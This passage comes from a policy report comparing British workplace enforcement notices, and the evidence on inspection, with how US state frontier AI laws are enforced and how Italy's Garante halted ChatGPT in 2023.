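A business that has to stop an activity loses income, and it may also lose its reputation and its chance of winning contracts. HSE told the Supreme Court that companies very often appeal to stay off the public register. A successful appeal keeps them off it, because HSE delays registration to allow for appeals and does not register a notice that the tribunal cancels.

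The Act lets an inspector withdraw a prohibition notice only before it takes effect, so an immediate notice cannot be withdrawn. An appeal appears to be the only way to remove a notice already in force, even if the company's evidence has convinced the inspector that the notice was a mistake. HSE suggested that in such a case the inspector would not enforce the notice. Lady Black rejected this because the company's reputation would still be damaged and it could still be prosecuted, however unlikely that was. The inspector might also remain unconvinced, and then somebody else would have to decide who was right.

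Unless it wins an appeal, an employer might have to do pointless work before it can restart, such as replacing steel that was already sound. Letting inspectors withdraw mistaken prohibition notices would avoid some of this. Companies might then press inspectors to change their minds, but the same pressure already exists with improvement notices, which inspectors can withdraw.

A business that wins its appeal should not expect compensation. Section 24 doesn't mention payment for losses, and the courts have ruled out the most obvious alternative, suing the inspector for negligence. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), the claimant ran a bungee-jumping business from a mobile crane. An HSE inspector advised local councils that nobody should use the crane until it was certified for bungee jumping. The owner could not practicably get the certificate, and the local authority served a prohibition notice that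 effectively closed his business. The employment secretary then wrote that the inspector's advice went against HSE policy, and the authority withdrew its notices.

The owner sued the inspector and the authority, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. LawTeacher's *Harris v Evans* (2018), a summary for students, explains that the court held that inspectors owe businesses no duty of care to protect them from financial loss. The court reasoned that an inspector who feared being sued would put off decisions until further enquiries were complete, leaving the public in danger meanwhile. It added that Parliament must have known notices could cost businesses money, and had provided an appeal to limit the loss. A March 2026 update to the summary says the decision is still good law.

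The House of Lords took the same view in *Jain and Another v Trent Strategic Health Authority* (2009). A health authority had persuaded magistrates to cancel the registration of Mr and Mrs Jain's nursing home without warning the couple. The home closed immediately, and the Legal Action Group's *Jain v Trent Strategic Health Authority* reports that their only remedy was an appeal that took a relatively long time. The Lords decided that the authority owed the Jains no duty of care because, as Law Gazette's *Negligence* reports, such a duty might discourage officials from using powers meant to protect other people. But the judges thought the procedure appeared to breach the Jains' rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

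A business could therefore try a human rights claim after a mistaken prohibition notice, which is also issued without a hearing. Its case would probably be weaker than the Jains', because the business can ask a tribunal to suspend the notice while it appeals. How much this protects the business depends on how soon the tribunal considers the request and what the business can prove by then. Chevron did not have its laboratory report until eleven months after the inspection.

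Protecting inspectors from negligence claims is reasonable, since otherwise they would face the greatest risk when stopping the most dangerous activities, which are often the most profitable. But the public could compensate the business for a mistaken halt, so that it doesn't bear the whole loss. The judges worried that liability would make inspectors timid, but that concern is much weaker if a central fund pays and nobody has to prove that the inspector was careless. Such a fund would be affordable for stairways and bungee cranes, but a mistaken halt of a widely used AI model could cost far more. A developer could at least keep an exact copy of the halted model for both sides to test, which Chevron could not do with the panel that the axe had cut. Agreeing on a test would be harder, because AI has no equivalent of the British Standard for steel that settled Chevron's case.

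## What studies of inspection and enforcement have found

The notice against Chevron was one of thousands that British inspectors serve in a typical year. With so many notices, researchers can study how inspectors use them and whether workplaces become safer as a result.

### How often inspectors use notices

According to the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), inspectors served about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices in the year to March 2025. HSE completed 246 prosecutions in the same year and won 96 per cent of them.

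| Year | Improvement notices | Prohibition notices | All notices | Prosecutions | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 5,200 | 1,800 | 7,000 | 248 | 14,700 |
| 2024/25 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 246 | 13,200 |
| 2025/26 | No split given | No split given | Over 4,800 | 265 | 14,997 |

The 2023/24 notice and prosecution counts come from the law firm DAC Beachcroft. That year's inspection count comes from O'Neill (2026), *HSE IS BROKE*, an article in the campaigning magazine Hazards. The 2025/26 figures come from the solicitor Kevin Bridges, in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. According to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), HSE told its annual meeting in July 2026 that there had been only 250 prosecutions, so Bridges' prosecution total and HSE's may cover slightly different periods.

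Notices fell by 37 per cent between 2023/24 and 2024/25, and HSE gave no reason in its summary of the year. O'Neill blames a wider retreat from enforcement on funding cuts, political pressure to deregulate and managers who prefer a light touch, though he doesn't discuss notices specifically. Fewer inspections can explain only part of the fall, because inspections fell by about 10 per cent while the number of notices per 100 inspections fell from 48 to 33. Inspections recovered the next year, but the rate stayed at about 32. These rates are rough, because some notices follow accident investigations rather than inspections.

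HSE's shift towards inspecting for ill health probably isn't the main explanation, though an inspector may find it harder to spot a failure to protect workers' hearing than a missing guard. Health inspections made up just over half of the total in 2024/25 and nearly four fifths in 2025/26, according to provisional figures from HSE (2026), yet the rate of notices hardly changed. HSE may have defined health inspections differently in the two years. Inspectors may instead have dealt with more breaches by giving advice.

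Other countries' inspectors use the same two orders at very different rates.

| Regulator | Period | Visits | Improvement notices per 100 visits | Prohibition notices per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, Great Britain | 2024/25 | 13,200 | 24 | 9 |
| WorkSafe, New Zealand | 2025/26 | 12,880 | 36 | 8 |
| Health and Safety Authority, Ireland | 2025 | 11,968 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The New Zealand figures come from WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) and the Irish ones from Engineers Ireland's *Key developments for construction sector in HSA annual report 2025*. The regulators count visits differently and cover different industries, but a tenfold gap in improvement notices is too large to be explained by differences in counting alone. Irish inspectors gave written advice 9,531 times in 2025, so they seem to use it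 in some cases where a New Zealand inspector would issue a notice.

Irish inspectors used the mildest measures most often, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but their use of stronger measures doesn't fit the pyramid. They ordered work to stop as often as they ordered improvements. In Britain, HSE served nearly five prohibition notices for every prosecution it completed, although the pyramid implies that closure should be rarer than prosecution.

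New Zealand has been adding enforcement options between the mildest and the most severe. WorkSafe introduced formal warnings and began accepting enforceable undertakings before laying charges. These undertakings are binding promises a business makes to avoid prosecution. WorkSafe accepted nine in 2025/26, up from three the year before.

HSE's yearly summary doesn't count appeals, so there is no current success rate to report. The best guide is still Myers's finding that businesses appeal against few notices and win few of those appeals. But a single appeal can matter a great deal. Three people died over ten years on Cambridgeshire County Council's guided busway, a concrete track for fast buses beside paths for walkers and cyclists. Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions* reports that the council appealed against enforcement action instead of dealing with the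 risks, and that more people were killed or badly hurt in the meantime. A court fined the council £6 million in April 2025.

Businesses mostly report that they do what inspectors ask. In 2024/25, 77 per cent of the duty-holders HSE surveyed said they had acted because of a visit. In New Zealand, 95 per cent of surveyed workplaces that identified improvements after an assessment said they had made them or were making them. But these businesses were reporting to the regulator that inspects them, and the changes they make may not prevent injuries.

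### Inspections and injuries

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors choose where to go and often visit after an accident. Suppose a sawmill that normally has four injuries a year has nine in one year and is then inspected. It will probably have about four the next year even if the inspection has no effect, but comparing the two years would suggest that the inspection prevented five injuries.

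David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California's safety regulator had been randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine and colleagues compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and no rise in business failures.

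The best evidence that inspection works comes from inspections assigned at random, but it doesn't show which part of the visit mattered. An inspector may point out hazards the owner had missed, order repairs, impose a fine, or just remind managers that somebody is watching.

In *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement*, Emile Tompa and colleagues (2016) graded the evidence from earlier studies. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern among Pennsylvania manufacturers in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates, 1998–2005*. Injuries fell by 19 to 24 per cent a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty.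 The study found no such fall after inspections without a penalty, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

The Californian result is compatible with this. If inspectors had penalised half the workplaces they visited, and those workplaces had improved by about 19 per cent while the rest had not improved, the average improvement would have been close to 9.4 per cent.

These findings give less support for fines over improvement notices than they seem to. An improvement notice carries no fine unless the business ignores it. Inspectors penalise workplaces where they have found something wrong, and a workplace that passes its inspection can hardly become safer because of it. American law also requires an inspector's citation to set a date for correcting the violation. A citation with a penalty therefore roughly combines an improvement notice with a fine, and studies that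 compare it with a visit that led to neither can't show which of the two reduced injuries.

### Publicity

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) measured how much publicity about one business's violations influences its neighbours. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American federal regulator, began issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a threshold, typically $40,000. A workplace with $41,000 of penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release, so Johnson compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below the threshold.

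After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

HSE's register probably has a weaker effect than a press release, which a local newspaper may print, because people have to look up notices on the register themselves. Still, Johnson's result supports Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that firms learn from what happens to other firms, at least when they are close neighbours in the same trade.

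### Tests of escalation

None of these studies tests whether a regulator should begin gently and become tougher, but Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tried to do so in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They used a survey of large Australian businesses, some of which the country's competition and consumer regulator had investigated, to examine whether the regulator had responded to each firm's conduct as the theory recommends. They found little sign of tit-for-tat in practice and only limited support for the benefits the theory predicts.

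The survey is a limited test because Nielsen and Parker relied on managers' descriptions of how the regulator had treated them, and a manager who resents a fine may remember the whole investigation as unfair. Their finding that regulators rarely used tit-for-tat is a bigger problem for the strategy, which can't do much good if regulators seldom carry it out.

In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) followed Australian nursing homes from one inspection to the next to test how the manner of enforcement affects compliance. Compliance improved when inspectors clearly disapproved of breaches but still treated managers with respect. It got worse when inspectors humiliated managers, and also when they were understanding but did not show disapproval. This fits the theory well, though Braithwaite was one of the theory's founders.

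The strongest evidence for escalation comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat offenders more heavily and puts the worst on a list of high-priority violators. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used plants' investment decisions to estimate how much each plant wanted to avoid fines and the list. They calculated that damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent if the agency fined first-time and repeat offenders alike, keeping fines constant. The figure comes from a model, and nobody has tested it by experiment, but the logic is sound. An operator that knows its next violation will cost much more has a reason to install pollution-control equipment now, so the regulator can deter violations without often imposing the largest fines.

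### Orders to stop

Very little research separates the effect of notices from that of other enforcement, especially for orders to stop work. American mines should be the best place to study such orders, because federal inspectors visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year and can order miners out of a dangerous area (a withdrawal order). In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth (2004) tried more than 200 statistical models of these inspections and chose the one most favourable to the regulator. They still concluded that the money spent on inspections would save more lives elsewhere. Their result suggests that inspecting an already heavily inspected industry more often may add little, but it doesn't show whether withdrawal orders work, because they measured enforcement in general.

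*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, with a regulator that could order polluting plants to close. The researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at about half of 960 plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the inspectors chose, and the researchers estimated that a visit chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one, although the regulator still had poor information about which plants were worst. Here too, the researchers tested inspections, not closure orders.

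No experiment is needed to show that closing an unsafe stairway stops people from falling through it. The open questions about stop orders are whether businesses obey them, whether the hazard returns after work restarts, and whether the orders move the danger somewhere else. Regulators can't issue stop orders at random to find out, because that would leave some workers in danger. But some inspectors are stricter than others, and where an office assigns them to sites more or less by chance, a researcher could compare what happens after visits by strict and lenient inspectors. HSE's register and its inspection records would be a good starting point.

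### What carries over to frontier AI

These methods work because injuries are common and there are many workplaces. Suppose instead that each AI developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that inspection cuts this to 0.9 per cent. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 150,000 developer-years with inspections and as many without. With five inspected developers, collecting the data with inspections would take 30,000 years. Researchers will therefore never be able to show with these methods that notices prevent AI catastrophes, and a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that notices work.

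A regulator could measure events that are more frequent than disasters, such as security breaches or failed safety tests, but a fall in these may not mean that the risk of disaster has fallen. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so BP had reduced injuries without controlling the risk of an explosion. A regulator that counts a chatbot's harmful answers could similarly miss a developer's failure to contain a much more dangerous model.

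The finding that inspection changes behaviour should apply to AI better than the others, because it is about how managers react when an outsider finds a specific fault and expects them to fix it. The fault could be a missing access control as easily as a missing machine guard. The inspector must be able to recognise it, however, and in Gujarat poor information greatly limited what the regulator achieved, even though it could close plants. With only a few AI developers, a regulator could inspect them all, so targeting would matter less, but it would still have to decide which models and internal uses to examine.

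The effect is unlikely to be the same size for AI companies. A 9.4 per cent reduction in ordinary injuries is valuable across thousands of workplaces, but the same reduction in a catastrophic risk would leave most of the risk in place. Haviland and colleagues found no benefit at workplaces with more than 250 employees, which suggests that enforcement may be less effective at large AI companies, though a big factory's injury rate may be a bad guide to how a software company responds. Fines that influence a small manufacturer may also have little effect on a company with billions in revenue.

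Publicity also loses much of its advantage among frontier AI developers. One press release could have as much effect as 210 inspections because it influenced many nearby workplaces, but a notice against one frontier developer could influence only a handful of rivals. Those rivals would certainly hear about it, however, and they compete for the same customers and staff.

A regulator can still escalate pressure on a developer that repeatedly misses deadlines or leaves known weaknesses open, since these breaches are visible and usually cause limited harm. But the air-pollution result doesn't resolve Baldwin and Black's objection about the gravest risks.

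Britain's railways resemble frontier AI more closely than Californian workshops do, because a specialist regulator deals repeatedly with a small number of large, known companies. ORR's *Investigation and enforcement* records that the rail regulator served four improvement notices and no prohibition notices in 2024/25. An AI regulator might also serve very few notices. A low count alone wouldn't show whether the companies were safe, whether they complied before the regulator needed to put anything in writing, or whether the regulator was reluctant to act.

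## American state AI laws, which are enforced by lawsuit

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier AI, but none lets an official serve anything like a British improvement or prohibition notice. To enforce these laws, the state attorney general has to sue the developer. Congress may still override all three.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

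Under California's SB 53, the state can mostly hold a developer only to promises the developer wrote itself, so a company can comply by promising little and doing it. In its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't impose a general duty to do so.

New York came closer to imposing a general duty in 2025, when its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the act close to SB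 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other laws does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the attorney general gets a redacted copy, so the attorney general could begin a suit with much of the evidence already gathered. A developer can still change its framework without approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

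| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
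| **Who enforces the main duty** | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| **Injunction clause** | Only for whistleblowers | None | None |
| **Official can order a correction or halt without a court** | No | No | No |

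The Californian exception protects employees who report dangers. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that they can sue for an injunction and their legal fees. The injunction could stop a developer from punishing an employee, but would not make it withdraw the model the employee was worried about.

Accounts conflict on how New York's RAISE Act can be enforced. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the attorney general can obtain injunctions, but the enforcement clause, the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), provides only for a civil penalty. The version the governor first signed appears to have included injunctions, which may explain the discrepancy. Davis Wright Tremaine also says the new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services has broad enforcement authority.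 The office can make rules, but none of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has a heading about orders or suspensions.

The office does have one sanction of its own. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) doesn't provide for refusing or cancelling a filing, so the filing differs from a licence, which an official might take away. If a company fails to file, the office can charge it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. The daily charge comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered. It applies to missing or false paperwork,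 regardless of how safe the model is.

### SB 1047 and the laws of September 2026

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would also have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

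The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. For a first violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million, fifty times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. No official could have ordered a shutdown without going to a judge. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes SB 53, by the same author, as a pared-down version of this bill.

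In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to take steps, by January 2028, towards selecting and regulating expert organisations that assess AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An early draft would have let private bodies certify models and withdraw the certificates, but the legislature dropped this provision.

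Under AB 1405, anyone selling the AI audits it covers must register from January 2029, and the agency can remove a dishonest auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law gives an official the power to correct or stop a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in a June essay that the release of a frontier model should be "blocked or reversed" if the model failed safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators, quotes the essay at length.

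### One breach, followed through a suit

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test of its safeguards against biological weapons before any release. On 1 March 2027 it releases a model in California without the test. It has broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

The attorney general must investigate first, and how long this takes depends largely on how much is public. In 2020 California sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors, about four months after the law it relied on took effect. How the drivers worked was already widely known. In New York the attorney general subpoenaed Exxon Mobil in November 2015 over what it had told investors about climate change, and did not sue until October 2018. A missed test should be easier to prove than a misleading forecast, so this example allows four months for the investigation. The state then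 files its complaint on 1 July. The developer has 30 days to respond and can keep selling the model.

SB 53's enforcement clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), allows only monetary penalties. To have a model withdrawn, the attorney general would need to add a claim under another statute, probably California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. The developer would reply that the legislature included an injunction clause in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. The attorney general probably has the better argument, because California courts have long treated breaches of other statutes as unlawful practices under the Unfair Competition Law, though the argument appears untested for SB 53.

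The other states would similarly have to rely on laws outside their AI statutes. Illinois's AI law preserves remedies under existing law, including the state's consumer fraud statute. New York's attorney general could use a statute against repeated illegality or the general consumer law. Venable's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* (2025) lists injunctions among the remedies under the consumer law. New York's legislature has provided for injunctions more directly in other laws. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 604-B*, as published by Public.Law, a judge who finds a violation can forbid further violations without proof that anyone was hurt.

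In an emergency, the attorney general can ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-lived injunction that a judge can grant within a day or two. In California the state would have to show that great or irreparable injury would occur before the court could hold a proper hearing. If the judge grants the order without normal notice to the developer, the court must hold that hearing within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason.

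At the hearing the judge decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. California judges consider how likely the state is to win at trial, and whether refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Federal courts are stricter. Under *Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship is in its favour, and that the order serves the public interest.

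Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, turned the weighing of harms into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v Hospital Products* (1986). The court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>

where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and *H*<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it.

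Suppose the attorney general has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and withdrawing the model until trial would cost the developer $300 million. The right-hand side is then $90 million, so the expected harm to the public must exceed about $129 million. If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the court should grant the injunction if the lack of the test raises the chance of catastrophe before trial by more than about 0.26 percentage points. Judges rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows that the dispute is about the size of that increase. The state's experts might put it at 1 percentage point and the developer's at 0.01, and nobody has a good way of measuring it.

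If the California legislature has specifically provided for injunctions, a public body that will probably win its case benefits from a presumption that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant (*IT Corp v County of Imperial*, 1983). The attorney general could have used this presumption under SB 1047, but probably can't under SB 53, which mentions no remedy against a developer except penalties.

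The state had a specific injunction clause to use against Uber and Lyft, but it still waited 97 days for an injunction. It sued on 5 May 2020, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August. The Court of Appeal suspended the injunction before the companies had to obey it, then upheld it in October. In November voters passed a ballot measure exempting the companies, so the injunction never took effect.

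California's rule on appeals is otherwise close to Britain's. An appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders a company to do something, but not one that only orders it to stop. An order to run the missing test would therefore be suspended during an appeal unless a court intervened, while a ban on offering the model would normally stay in force. The developer might argue that taking down a model already on the market counts as doing something, so an appeal should suspend that order too.

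Next comes discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants shows how long a contested case can take. The state sued in May 2016, the trial began in July 2019 and the judge ruled in January 2020. The appeal took until April 2022. Applying these intervals to the AI developer gives the following timetable.

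| Step | Date | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the promised test | 1 March 2027 | |
| Complaint | 1 July 2027 | Uber and Lyft, about four months |
| Preliminary injunction, if the judge grants one | 6 October 2027 | Uber and Lyft, 97 days |
| Judgment after trial | March 2031 | Johnson & Johnson, 44 months after the complaint |
| Decision on appeal | May 2033 | Johnson & Johnson, another 26 months |

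By 2031 the developer would have replaced the model several times. The penalty might be larger than it looks if a court counted many violations. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million after the courts counted about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. Under SB 53 a court would have to decide whether releasing one untested model to a million people was one violation or many, and a single violation seems more likely.

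A notice would have been faster, but an inspector also needs time to gather evidence, and HSE spent months doing so before it served the West Dorset notice. A fair comparison starts when the official has the evidence. A prohibition notice can then stop an activity the same day, and an improvement notice can require a remedy in as little as three weeks. A temporary restraining order takes a day or two, so a suit can be almost as fast in an obvious emergency. A suit takes longer when experts disagree about the danger, because a judge may want weeks of evidence before ordering anything.

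### Is a suit all or nothing?

An attorney general has several options between suing and doing nothing. One is to send a warning letter, as 44 attorneys general did in August 2025 to AI companies whose chatbots might have sexual conversations with children. A letter takes little effort and may work on a company that values its reputation, but a company commits no offence by ignoring it.

Some laws include a cure period, a fixed time for a business to fix a breach before the state may sue. Texas's 2025 AI law gives 60 days. A cure period is the nearest American equivalent of an improvement notice, since the business gets written notice of its failure and a deadline. But a business that misses the deadline only risks a lawsuit, whereas ignoring an improvement notice is a crime. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 don't include a cure period for breaches of the framework, though an attorney general could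 offer one informally.

A negotiated undertaking can go much further. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation after it accepted several conditions, including that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. No American state could have imposed that condition under its frontier AI law. The attorneys general got it because OpenAI was controlled by a charity and wanted to avoid a fight with them over restructuring. If a court adopts such an agreement as a consent judgment, a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt, so the agreement can be as binding as a notice.

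An attorney general therefore has several ways to respond to a cooperative developer. An uncooperative developer can refuse all of them except an injunction, which requires a judge. That developer also has a strong bargaining position if the worst likely outcome is a $1 million penalty years later. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that firms gain by delaying when intermediate sanctions are weak, and a developer earning millions of dollars a day from a model has an obvious reason to delay.

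### The case for courts

Chevron had to obey a notice about stairways that a laboratory later found sound. In a lawsuit, an independent judge considers the evidence before the business has to stop, so an official with a weak case is less likely to halt a safe model used by millions of people. This review matters more because a developer wrongly halted in California would probably bear the loss, as it would after a British notice. American courts normally require a private plaintiff to post a bond to cover losses from a mistaken injunction, but California exempts public bodies.

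Courts also let each side test the other's evidence. New York's attorney general investigated Exxon for about three years before suing, and the judge ruled after a trial in 2019 that the state had failed to prove its case. Officials who had worked on a case for that long could easily have convinced themselves that it was strong. The same could happen to an AI regulator attached to one theory of how a model might cause harm.

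The political argument for courts is weaker. Voters elect the attorneys general of all three states, and an ambitious attorney general might want to stop an unpopular company's model shortly before an election, which a judge can refuse to do. But an attorney general may also choose not to sue a large local employer, and a judge can't start a case. Many trial judges in these states face elections too, though usually less often and with less publicity.

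Britain also provides independent review, but after the notice takes effect. If the official and the developer disagree about a danger, the public bears the risk while an American court considers a suit. Under a British prohibition notice, the developer loses revenue while a tribunal considers its appeal. Waiting for a judge seems right when a breach could at worst mislead some customers. But if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a few weeks' lost revenue is the smaller harm, even if most such alarms turn out to be false. The three states could shorten the wait considerably, without letting any official stop a model, by restoring the injunction clause from SB 1047 and requiring courts to hear injunction applications within days.

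## Two AI products halted by regulators, ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise in California

Two regulators have each stopped an AI product without a court order, which an American attorney general would need. In March 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country. That October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took the driverless taxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, off the road.

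### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order against OpenAI.

The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently, without going to court. If the company disobeys, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The president could sign alone because the matter was urgent, but the order would have lapsed if the Garante's four-member board had not ratified it soon afterwards,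 which it did on 8 April. A British inspector's prohibition notice needs no such confirmation.

According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the Garante's main grounds were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much of it to train its models. The Garante also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. A British inspector could not have served a prohibition notice on these grounds, because none of them involves a risk of serious injury. The Garante needed only to suspect breaches of data protection law, and its investigation had barely begun.

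The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, records that OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and offered to cooperate.

The jurist Azzollini (2023) pointed out in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that the Garante had restricted the use of personal data and had not ordered OpenAI to block the service. This made little difference to Italian users, since ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user types. But the block didn't affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used in training, and the model went on answering questions about them from users outside Italy. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy.

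### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April asking to meet, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante issued a second order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), with nine measures. The table groups some of them.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, and link to it where users register | 30 April |
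| Let people object to the use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or erased | 30 April |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April |
| Ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who gave an age under 18 | 30 April |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May |
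| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, with work to start by 30 September |

Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The Garante therefore did not require OpenAI to get consent from everyone whose data it used.

This second order worked much like an improvement notice. It rested on Article 58(2)(d), which lets an authority order a company to comply with the GDPR in a specified way by a specified date. The Garante also agreed to suspend the March order once OpenAI had carried out the measures due by 30 April. OpenAI could then return without a further decision, as it could have under a prohibition notice. But a prohibition notice has to specify from the start what must be remedied, whereas OpenAI had no list of required measures for the first 12 days of the halt.

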